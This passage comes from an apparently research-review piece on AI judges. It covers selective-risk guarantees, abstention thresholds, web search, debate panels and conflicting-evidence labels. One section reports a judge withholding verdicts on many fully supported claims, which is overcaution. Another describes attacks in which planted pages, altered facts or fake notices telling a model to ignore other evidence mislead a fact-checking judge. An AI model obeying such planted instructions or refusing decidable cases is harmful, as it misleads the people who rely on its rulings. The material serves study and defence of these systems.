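A certified selective risk of 5% is an average over all the cases on which the judge rules, not the chance that any one verdict is wrong. If a judge makes 50 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and 30 of them are among its 40 verdicts on forged receipts, its selective risk is 5% overall but 75% on forged receipts. An operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of case, but each kind then needs its own 59 or 299 flawless verdicts.

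New cases must also resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though at a target of 85% its coverage fell from 63% to 55%. Badshah and colleagues tried a larger change, calibrating on RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors, and testing on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena. The error rate rose to 15–20%, above the 10% ceiling. When they swapped the calibration and test data, it fell to 3.5–6.7%, and the judges abstained more than they needed to.

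None of these experiments included anyone trying to fool the judge, for example by resubmitting a case it gets wrong. The operator could add false claims argued by a skilled advocate to the calibration set. The threshold would then account for that advocate's skill and that proportion of false claims, but the guarantee would no longer hold if a better advocate appeared or the same one submitted more often. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before the judge abstains, but its guarantee also depends on a labelled calibration set.

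Errors in the calibration labels also limit what can be guaranteed. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect judge appears to err on a tenth of its cases, and a 10% ceiling becomes almost impossible to certify. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Llama-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 2%. The random label errors made the judge abstain more often, but its error rate against the original labels stayed below the ceiling.

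Mistakes that annotators and judges share instead make the threshold too loose. If both prefer fluent answers, the judge's approval of a fluent but false answer counts as correct in the calibration set. A guarantee of 90% agreement with annotators can then hold while the judge accepts many false claims.

Labels based on objective correctness avoid this problem, and benchmarks that use them can be much harder. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the two smaller Qwen models were right only 58% and 60% of the time. With a 10% ceiling on the error rate, SCOPE let them rule on 2% and 11% of cases. Today's strongest models would surely rule on more. But a calibration set can include only disputes that somebody has settled, and those may be easier than the ones people want a judge for.

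## Benchmark experiments: gathering evidence before abstaining

A threshold can stop a judge from giving a doubtful verdict, but it leaves the case undecided. Before abstaining, the judge could try to resolve its doubt by looking for facts that aren't in the file or by reviewing the existing ones, perhaps with other models arguing about them. In recent experiments, new facts have helped far more than new arguments, but only when nobody had tampered with the facts.

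### Searching the web when memory isn't enough

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026), by the team behind SCOPE, tests a judge that can search for evidence before abstaining. The judge receives a factual question and another model's answer, and labels the answer true or false.

1. The judge first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts that verdict.
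2. Otherwise, the system enters the question into a web search engine and shows the judge the titles, snippets and addresses of the top three results. The judge gives a new verdict, and the system accepts it if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

Uncertainty is again the entropy of the judge's probability that the answer is true. The operator tries every pair of thresholds on a calibration set, keeps those whose binomial upper bound on the error rate is under the ceiling, and picks the pair that lets the judge rule most often.

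The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: TriviaQA (quiz questions), NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one article). Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the questions, and four small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged the answers. The table shows the judges' coverage on Qwen3-8B's answers with selective risk capped at 20%, first when they relied on memory alone and then when they could search.

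| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% → 91% | 1% → 14% | 4% → 100% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 100% | 7% → 82% | 3% → 100% | 5% → 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 15% → 100% | 35% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 100% | 22% → 83% | 21% → 100% | 40% → 85% |

Coverage rose mainly because the verdicts became more accurate. On PopQA, search results raised the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. The resulting 12% error rate was below the ceiling, so the judge no longer had to abstain at all.

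In one example, a judge called it "a well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The search results named Johnny Depp, and the judge reversed its verdict. But under the two-threshold rule, a judge searches only when its probabilities indicate doubt, so if its memory is wrong and its uncertainty is low, it rules without searching.

The gains were smaller on answers from the larger Llama model, where no judge ruled on more than 53% of HotpotQA at the 20% ceiling. At a 5% ceiling, no judge's coverage exceeded 21%, and in most combinations it was 5% or less. Training an uncertainty score on the Qwen3-8B judge's own correct and incorrect verdicts raised coverage at the 5% ceiling from zero to 71% on PopQA but lowered it from 12% to zero on TriviaQA.

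Searching doesn't always reduce a judge's uncertainty. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, the search results raised its uncertainty on 14% of PopQA questions and 29% of HotpotQA questions, with the other two benchmarks in between. That may be right if the sources disagree or cover only half the question, and the judge then abstains under the second threshold. Showing a judge nine results instead of three made little difference on three of the benchmarks but cut coverage on PopQA from 48% to 36% (for Llama's answers).

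### How much the facts themselves contributed

The second reading differs from the first in both instructions and evidence. To separate their effects, the researchers gave the Qwen3-8B judge the search prompt with the results left blank. They also tried just asking it whether its first verdict was correct.

| Procedure, 20% ceiling | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | 59% | 5% |
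| Memory, then ask the judge to check itself | 60% | 7% |
| Memory, then the search prompt without results | 83% | 57% |
| Memory, then the search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

The prompt with no search results in it accounts for 52 of the 69 points gained on HotpotQA. Search results added 17 points on each benchmark, and asking the judge to check itself added almost nothing. The paper's text puts the procedures without search results at 7% or less on HotpotQA, which contradicts its table. A judge told to rely on search results may become readier to reject answers when it finds none, which would help if it had been accepting too many. Whatever the reason, an operator should run the empty prompt as a control before paying for searches.

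The coverage figures also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. They used a separate model to compare each answer with a reference answer, allowing for differences in wording. When they required an exact match instead, the Qwen3-14B judge's coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% ceiling fell from 56% to zero, because many correct answers were marked wrong, which inflated the judge's apparent error rate.

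Web results change over time, so a threshold that was safe when it was set may not stay safe. About three months after the first searches, the researchers repeated them for TriviaQA and HotpotQA and kept the old thresholds. The old and new lists of pages had an average overlap of 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, on a scale from 0 (no shared pages) to 1 (all shared). The average error rate still stayed under every ceiling, and coverage changed by six points at most. At the 20% ceiling on HotpotQA, coverage fell from 74% to 72%. This is good evidence that the thresholds still work after ordinary turnover in search results, but the experiment didn't test results that someone had changed to fool the judge.

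### The guarantee covers one pair of thresholds

The paper proves its guarantee for a pair of thresholds that the operator fixes before looking at the calibration set. The main procedure instead tries many pairs, up to a million when there are 1,000 calibration cases, and keeps the pair with the highest coverage.

An appendix describes a variant with the Bonferroni correction, which lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.00000005 for a million pairs. With 800 accepted calibration cases and a 20% ceiling, the ordinary test allows an observed error rate of up to almost 18%, while the corrected test allows only about 13%. The correction greatly reduces coverage when the judge's true error rate is close to the ceiling, as it did for the Qwen3-8B judge.

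| Benchmark | 10% ceiling, main procedure | 10% ceiling, corrected | 20% ceiling, main procedure | 20% ceiling, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

The rise from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open comes without a proven guarantee. With a guarantee, the judge would rule on 5% of the cases. The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases and tend to pass or fail together. In the experiments, the main procedure kept the average error rate under the ceiling, but an average over 100 random splits doesn't show how often a single calibration let the error rate exceed it.

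A less demanding fix would be to choose the pair on one half of the calibration set and test only that pair on the other half. A single test needs no correction for multiple testing, so the operator would test on only half the data but keep the full δ.

### When the search results are misleading

None of these experiments included planted pages, and *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that most fact-checking research assumes an honest collection of sources. But a party to a dispute can plant a web page, and a judge that reads only search snippets may never open it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with search tools often answer from snippets alone, and warns that this may lead them to repeat misleading text.

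Judges handle missing evidence much better than false evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with five passages each, and told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When none of the passages held the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one of the five was a genuine passage with the correct name, date or number changed to a wrong one, they answered 41.6%. In 63% of those answers they repeated the planted error, and in only 3% did they give the correct answer. The instruction made the models check whether they had enough information to answer, and a convincing false passage meets that test.

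One defence is to compare the answer with the model's memory and abstain if they conflict. In Setiawan's tests, this cut the share of questions answered from misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. Search is most useful when the model's memory is wrong. It raised the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy on PopQA from 44% to 88%, so it must have corrected the judge's verdict on at least 44% of the questions. Abstaining on every conflict would have discarded all those corrections.

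Larger models are also vulnerable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave models 638 claims with three documents each and replaced none, one, two or all three with misleading ones. They used four attacks: two types of newly written false passages, real documents with key facts altered, and fake official notices that told the model to ignore the other evidence. The model had to pick one of six labels, from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain", so accuracy was only about 50% even without misleading documents. The table shows the range across the four attacks for GPT-5.4 when it judged directly and when it used RAFTS, a method that has the model build arguments for and against the claim from the same documents.

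| Documents replaced | Direct judging | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 52% |
| One of three | 38–46% | 9–27% |
| Two of three | 8–33% | 7–19% |
| All three | 2–18% | 9–15% |

With one bad document, RAFTS, which argues both sides, chose the correct label much less often than direct judging did, but many of its errors were near misses. On a scale that gives partial credit for a neighbouring label, RAFTS scored 61–71 out of 100 and direct judging scored 64–74. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods were also much closer in exact accuracy, at 31–49% for RAFTS and 39–48% for direct judging. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that arguing both sides offsets the effect of a bad document, but the harm from arguing seems to vary by model.

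STEEL, a method that assesses evidence in stages, resisted the fake notices much better than direct judging did. When all three documents were fake notices, GPT-5.4 was 43% accurate with STEEL and 2% accurate with direct judging. When the other three attacks replaced all the documents, its accuracy with STEEL was only 6–14%. A defence against instructions hidden in documents therefore does not necessarily protect against altered facts.

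*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) compared altering evidence with deleting it. On English claims, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 80% of the time with intact evidence. Deleting 40% of the relevant sentences lowered that to 56%, and altering 40% lowered it to 22%. But the study counts only "refuted" as correct, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model switching to "not enough evidence", which a judge should sometimes do.

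Evidence can mislead a judge even when it contains nothing false. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date when they also see a record of amendments with a link missing. The judges followed the record over the documents, and they caught fewer outdated documents even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement.

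Misleading evidence can also overturn a sound judgment. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserted misleading findings into medical cases, which lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. Even when the model already had enough evidence, these findings shifted it towards the wrong diagnosis. A judge that keeps collecting evidence after it has enough therefore gives an adversary more chances to mislead it.

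### More argument over the same evidence

A judge can avoid planted pages by using only the case file and reasoning more about it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this approach on their 300 claims. When their smallest judge read the passages five times in different orders and took a vote, it got 196 claims right, compared with 186 for a single reading. They also built a "Tribunal", in which two model roles quote evidence for and against the claim, a third checks the quotations, and a program derives the verdict. On its own, the Tribunal got 153 to 164 claims right because it abstained on almost half. Using its verdict where it reached one and the judge's verdict elsewhere gave 195 correct verdicts. The Tribunal thus did no better than asking the same model five times, at a similar cost.

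In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5. A skeptic looked for unsupported parts of a claim, a defender looked for ways the evidence supported it, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every detail. They gave separate verdicts, read each other's arguments and then voted again. Across six benchmarks with 1,950 examples, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below. Two benchmarks showed reliable gains and one showed a reliable loss.

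Even the gains may not come from discussion at all, because the single judge was a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji replaced it with a reasoning model on three of the benchmarks, the panel scored 1.3 to 2.3 points lower than the new judge on all three. Its 8.5-point lead on one of them became a 1.3-point deficit. A fair test would compare the panel with a single GPT-5.5 judge, which the study doesn't do.

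In the panel's internal records, most second-round arguments stayed close to what the members had already written. The changes in accuracy came largely from a shift in how readily the panel accepted claims, and an operator could get much the same effect by changing the threshold for accepting them. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel accepted 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, and both rejected about the same share of unsupported ones. On another benchmark, the panel rejected more unsupported claims than the single judge but also more supported ones.

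Rewriting the panel's instructions improved its accuracy only slightly. Ji used an automated method to rewrite the three roles and compared seven new versions with the original on 120 fresh examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53% to 59%. All seven additional correct verdicts were on cases where the original panel had abstained, which the study scores as an error. The rewrite may also have turned other abstentions into wrong verdicts, which wouldn't change the score but would matter under Chow's rule.

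On 49 of the 120 examples, the panel was wrong under every version. The defender and the domain expert made mostly the same mistakes (their errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark). Two matching votes settled the verdict, so they could outvote the skeptic when the skeptic was right. Stated confidence did not help identify these cases. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 63% of the time.

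### Stopping when the verdicts settle

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, describes a method for deciding when to end a discussion among AI judges. Seven copies of a model judge a question, read each other's reasoning and judge again, for up to ten rounds. The discussion ends earlier if the panel's results have become stable.

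1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are right on each question in a test set.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these counts. The researchers combine two beta-binomial distributions, so the fit can have one peak for panels that mostly succeed and another for panels that mostly fail.
3. Find the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the previous round's (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).
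4. Stop when the gap has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

The adaptive method stopped after two to eight rounds, most often five, and its accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the adaptive method took four to eight rounds, and always stopping after three gave accuracy within 0.6 points of the adaptive method's on every benchmark.

The full discussion beat a simple majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, often by less than the margin of error. The largest gain in accuracy was from 77.8% to 81.8%, for Gemini on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. The largest drop was from 81.8% to 74.0%, for Llama-3.1-8B on sports questions. Hu and colleagues also tried an existing format in which two sides argue for opposite answers before a judge. With Gemini, this format scored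 below a single judge on four of five benchmarks.

The stopping test counts correct judges, so it needs questions with known answers. It also gives one stopping point for a whole set of questions. An operator could use it to choose the number of rounds in advance, but a judge can't use it to decide whether a particular dispute needs another round.

A stable panel can still be wrong. By the second round on JudgeBench, most panels had either seven correct judges or none. Gemini's panels were right on 68% of the questions, so if nearly all of them were unanimous, roughly a third of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. More rounds would have changed nothing in those cases, because the discussion had already settled.

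Agreement is strong evidence only when the judges can make different mistakes. Suppose a case has two equally likely answers and each of seven independent judges is right 70% of the time. If all seven agree, they are right 99.7% of the time. If they are instead copies that always make the same mistakes, their shared verdict is right only 70% of the time, the same as one judge's. Discussion makes judges more likely to share mistakes because each sees what the others have concluded. Hu and colleagues prove that discussion beats a vote, but they assume that the judges' responses are independent once the underlying interpretation of the task is fixed, and that at least one judge starts with the right interpretation. A panel of copies that misread the evidence in the same way satisfies neither assumption.

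An operator who uses agreement between judges as a confidence score should record the verdicts before the judges see each other's answers, and preferably use different models as judges. Even then, the operator needs to measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong on the calibration set.

### When to ask for more evidence

These results suggest that a judge should ask for more evidence only if the missing fact exists, the judge can get it from a source that neither advocate controls, and the fact could change what the judge does. The rule for the value of information shows why each condition matters. Let r be the probability that the fact exists and the judge can obtain it independently, G the expected reduction in loss if it does, and f the cost of asking. If a failed request teaches the judge nothing, it should ask when

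r × G > f.

Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a parcel arrived, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0.20 for an abstention. Ruling requires 80% confidence, so the judge would abstain. The courier's delivery log, if there is one, would be right 90% of the time, whether or not the parcel arrived. If the log shows that the parcel arrived, the judge becomes about 95% sure and rules for the seller. If it shows that the parcel didn't arrive, the judge is about 79% sure of that and still abstains. The log reduces the expected loss from 0.20 to about 0.10, so G is about 0.10. If asking adds a loss of 0.03, it is worthwhile when the chance that the log exists is above about 29%.

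Searching for a fact that doesn't exist can do harm, because the search may still return results that seem to support an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models given unanswerable questions correctly abstained 89–99% of the time when the search returned only evidence against an answer, but just 16–20% of the time when every result seemed to support one. When results mislead in this way, the formula above overstates the value of searching.

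It matters just as much that the evidence is independent of the seller. Suppose a lying seller can sometimes get a false entry into the delivery log. If this works more than about 47% of the time, a log that favours the seller no longer justifies 80% confidence. An unfavourable log doesn't justify a ruling for the buyer either, so asking for the log doesn't help. A judge that still trusted the log would do worse than if it had abstained immediately. If every lying seller could plant an entry, the judge's expected loss would be about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for abstaining.

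A page that an AI judge finds through its own search isn't independent evidence if either party could have written it. Operators could list acceptable sources, such as the courier's records or an official register, before any dispute arises. They could also base the search query on the disputed question rather than on an advocate's wording. Several pages that copy one original should count as one source.

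The third condition rules out requests that only add reassurance. A judge that is 99% sure the parcel arrived would still be about 92% sure after an unfavourable log, so it has no reason to request the log.

Another round of argument usually fails the second condition because the advocates supply it. It can still help if it points to something the judge can check for itself, such as an overlooked line in a long contract or a mistake in a calculation. The judge should then ask for the page number or the faulty step, check it, and base any change in confidence on what it finds.

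## Controlled tests: whether judges use the option not to decide

A judge can have good reason to withhold a verdict when the evidence that would settle the case is missing, or when there is sound evidence on both sides. An example of the second is a courier's log that records a delivery at noon when a neighbour's camera shows an empty street all day. Searching for more evidence would help there only if it showed that one of the records was wrong. Some judging tasks therefore offer two separate labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". In tests, most judges use these labels too little, though some also withhold verdicts on cases they could have decided.

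### Taking a side on conflicting evidence

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims with evidence and labels from human annotators. The annotators had labelled 150 of the claims "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". The judges chose among the same four labels and read the annotators' evidence, so a failed search can't explain their mistakes.

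The prompt strongly favoured the label "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for the label, included an instruction not to label such cases simply "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting". A panel of three models, deciding by majority, still took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (19%). The table shows how four newer models did on their own.

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims | Took a side when evidence was missing | Correct on one-sided claims |
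| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 68% |

There were only 35 claims with missing evidence, so the middle column is imprecise. But the judges clearly underused both labels.

One of the conflicting claims was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refuted it for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

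The panel gave 113 verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and 35 of them were wrong. In 34 of those, the panel picked a side on a claim that the annotators had labelled "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". It picked the wrong side of a one-sided claim only once.

### Recognising the conflict and ruling anyway

To find out whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu showed them the same claims and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked them only to say whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, Terra reported both only 8% of the time and Sonnet only 12%.

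The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance, so the question remains open for them. The check required them to find both sides in 70% of the claims they had labelled "conflicting", but they did so in only 56% and 54%.

Asking about both sides may prompt a judge to look for them, so this test doesn't prove that the judges had noticed the conflict when they ruled. Another of Xu's experiments comes closer to showing this. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then ruled with the list available. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence against that side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33.

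Token probabilities ranked verdicts better than stated confidence did in the threshold experiments, but here they did not reveal the model's errors. In 57 cases where gpt-oss-120b took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was never among its 20 most likely next tokens. The model had to write out its reasoning before its verdict, and that reasoning had already determined the answer.

### What each remedy left over

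The biggest improvement came from adding a "conflicting" label. The panel took a side on 89% of the conflicting claims when it could choose only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", and on 19% when it could also choose "conflicting".

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When Xu gave the four newer judges a neutral prompt, with only the label names and a short gloss for each, they took a side on 59–64% of the conflicting claims, compared with 21–48% under the stronger prompt. But the stronger prompt probably also led judges to label more one-sided claims "conflicting" by mistake. Xu's table shows 2 to 15 more of these errors per 100 one-sided claims with the stronger prompt than with the neutral one, though Xu describes this difference in the text as an advantage of the stronger prompt.

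Xu then tried several filters on the panel's verdicts. One, the mixed-evidence check, uses a separate run of one of the panel's models to split the claim into parts, and blocks the verdict if the evidence on any part is mixed.

| Filter | Conflicting claims on which the panel took a side (of 150) | One-sided claims judged correctly (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 | 78 |
| No verdict if any member answers "conflicting" | 15 | 67 |
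| Average confidence of at least 0.90 | 16 | 65 |
| Mixed-evidence check | 15 | 65 |
| Mixed-evidence check and confidence of at least 0.85 | 13 | 64 |
| Mixed-evidence check and confidence of at least 0.90 | 9 | 56 |

The confidence threshold removed 12 unwarranted verdicts and 13 correct ones. It separated them poorly because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it was right. The first filter works because majority voting hides dissent. In 13 of the 27 unwarranted verdicts with complete records, two members had outvoted a third that declined to take a side.

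Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how common conflicting evidence is. If every withheld verdict counts as an abstention, the first filter reduces expected loss on these 250 claims when an abstention is less than about 54% as bad as an error. But Xu's sample contains far more conflicting claims than usual. The part of AVeriTeC that supplied all the one-sided claims has 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. At the same rates, the filter would prevent about 3 unwarranted verdicts there and lose about 47 correct ones, so it would reduce expected loss only if an abstention were less than about 7% as bad as an error.

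Having a judge list the evidence on both sides before ruling gave mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 18% of the conflicting claims, down from 29%, but it also called 20% of the one-sided claims conflicting, up from 9%. gpt-oss-120b took a side on 39% of the conflicting claims, down from 48%, with no increase in false "conflicting" labels, so its judgement improved. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 30% to 22% with a small and uncertain increase in false labels, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

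### How reliable the labels are

All these figures depend on the annotators' labels being correct, which Xu could not confirm. Two people independently relabelled 20 claims using the same written rules and agreed on only 10. One labelled three claims as truly conflicting and the other labelled two, with none in common. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may therefore be reasonable. For example, many readers would probably call the claim about face masks false and mention the lung patients as a minor exception.

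One person separately read the same 20 claims without their evidence and found that 9 had no definite meaning. Some gave no date, and others relied on words such as "unfair" or "secure". Neither more evidence nor a "conflicting" label solves that problem, so the judge should ask what the claim means if there is someone to ask.

Xu built a second set of conflicting claims by joining sentences from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia page. The four judges took a side on 24–38% of those. But some of the edits were probably updates, in which case ruling for the newer version would be right.

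Pavlíček and colleagues tested 300 claims from the same collection, and their best judge labelled only 7 of 45 conflicting claims (16%) correctly, compared with 37–72% for Xu's four judges. The prompt may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different models and only Pavlíček's mixed the evidence with passages written for other claims. Still, the low score fits Xu's finding that judges seldom choose "conflicting" unless the instructions give reasons for choosing it.

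### Ruling without the relevant evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested two related judges on 300 claims, leaving them only passages written for other claims. The smaller judge still ruled on 43 claims and the larger on 21. Their Tribunal, in which an auditor reads the quoted evidence, ruled on 38 claims with the smaller model as auditor and 25 with the larger.

One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a passage from another fact-check that mentioned "a prank website called React 365". The Tribunal with the small auditor treated this as evidence about where the vegan claim came from and ruled the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, so the automatic check on quotations didn't catch the mistake.

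Most of the verdicts given without evidence matched the annotators' labels (27 of the smaller judge's 43 and 17 of the larger judge's 21), perhaps because the models remembered the answers or the leftover passages helped. An operator who wants rulings based only on the case file should still count these verdicts as failures, because nobody could check them against the file.

### A panel that was never unsure

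In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) gave judges the option not to decide in a setting with no correct answers. The judges refereed a wargame about a security incident involving AI agents. Scripted players proposed actions and stated the odds that each would succeed, the referee set a difficulty, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so any change in outcome came from the referee.

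A panel of four models from different developers ruled on 378 actions. Each model gave a confidence with its ruling, and anything below 0.4 counted as "not sure". None of the 1,511 individual rulings counted as "not sure", as the lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. An option to abstain, like the one proposed for judges of prediction markets, has no effect if its threshold is below every confidence the judge states. Given the lowest and average confidence here, a threshold of 0.8 would have marked at least a sixth of the rulings as "not sure".

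Epstein expected rulings to be fragile when the panel's members disagreed widely. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's on 40 of the 378 actions, but the correlation between those differences and the spread of the members' ratings was only 0.02. This tests stability only indirectly, because the panel ruled on each action only once and a judge can depart from a rulebook consistently.

Two of the panel's models also worked as single referees and ruled on each case twice. The second run changed 14–16% of the outcomes when they were free to set the difficulty, and 3–6% when they could only adjust a number from the rulebook. These reversals show that a judge can rule differently on a second reading of a case without having said it was unsure. They don't prove that the judges were overconfident, because a small shift in difficulty can turn a success into a failure.

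### Taking sides when people disagree

People disagree so widely on some questions that a judge has little reason to name a winner. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collects about 900 such questions, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models first answered the questions and could choose a neutral answer. They then judged pairs of short arguments for opposite answers and could declare a tie.

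On controversial public questions, the models' rate of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared paired arguments than when they answered the question themselves. It was 35 to 75 points lower when they judged a full debate between two other copies of the model. The drop was much smaller on some other kinds of question. For example, it was 10 to 57 points when the models compared paired arguments about whether one event caused another.

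The tie rate depended mostly on which model judged the debate. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever models were debating.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. The instructions for comparing arguments told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so it may have picked the better-written argument without favouring the answer that argument supported. This difference doesn't matter when the verdict is used as a training reward, because training pushes the model being trained towards the winning side either way.

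### Scoring that rewards guessing

Judges may be reluctant to abstain because of how developers score language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. Xu points out that this would explain why judges underuse both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", but didn't test this explanation.

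*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes as a remedy the penalty described alongside Chow's rule, which makes answering worthwhile only above a stated confidence. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so the penalty at a 75% threshold is 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A judge that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering at that threshold, but would lose 1 point on average at a 90% threshold, where the penalty is 9 points.

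This rule gives a judge no reason to distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, since both count as abstaining and score zero. If the difference matters, "conflicting" should be scored like any other verdict, with a point when it is right and a penalty when it is wrong.

### Whether penalties change what models do

Simply stating the penalty to a model seems to have little effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models, reviews several earlier attempts. In one, leading models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but their choices still didn't maximise the expected score. In another, RiskEval, the abstention rate barely changed. Comparing the models' stated confidence with a threshold afterwards gave better scores. Whether and how the prompt offered an "I don't know" option often mattered more than the size of the penalty.

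Training on the penalty has had mixed results. According to the same review, a model trained with the threshold in its prompt learned to ignore it, while separate models trained for one penalty each did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence drove models' decisions when they could abstain freely on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Models may therefore abstain on roughly the right questions, but not at the confidence level they are asked to use. An operator can avoid this problem by having the judge report its confidence and letting a program apply the threshold.

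Most of these experiments had models answer questions rather than judge other people's claims. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges and scored them by Chow's loss, which penalizes both wrong choices and abstentions. Under one decision rule, removing the randomness from a Qwen judge's sampling raised its abstention rate by 14.7 percentage points and cut its wrong choices by 12.8 points, while its correct choices fell by only about 2 points. The estimated loss was lower if an abstention counted as less than 87% as bad as an error, but after allowing for chance, the data support that improvement only if it counted as less than about 17% as bad.

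The remedy can also fail if the scorer is a language model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models using a judge to grade their answers and gave 0.85 points for "I don't know". In one setting, the trained model abstained on only 17% of questions and got 33% wrong. With a judge that was much stricter about accepting answers, the model abstained on 63% and got 4% wrong without needing that credit, but its correct answers fell from 50% to 33%.

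A lenient judge weakens the incentive because it pays for some wrong answers. Let a be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and v the credit for abstaining, with no penalty for errors. Assuming the judge accepts every correct answer, answering pays when

p > (v − a)/(1 − a).

With v = 0.85 and a perfect grader, the model should answer only when it is more than 85% sure. If the grader accepts 60% of wrong answers, the threshold drops to about 63%. If it accepts more than 85% of wrong answers, even a blind guess scores better on average than saying it doesn't know.

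### Abstaining when the answer is there

Some judges abstain too often. The larger judge that Pavlíček and colleagues tested answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 supported claims. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but left out the names, so the larger judge abstained. The smaller judge called the missing names a minor gap and answered "supported", as the annotators had.

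The larger judge was following its instructions, which called for evidence of the whole claim. This caution helped when the evidence was missing but hurt when the evidence was present, so Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models differed mainly in how readily they decided. They also cite a debate-based fact-checker whose moderator, before special training, tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive.

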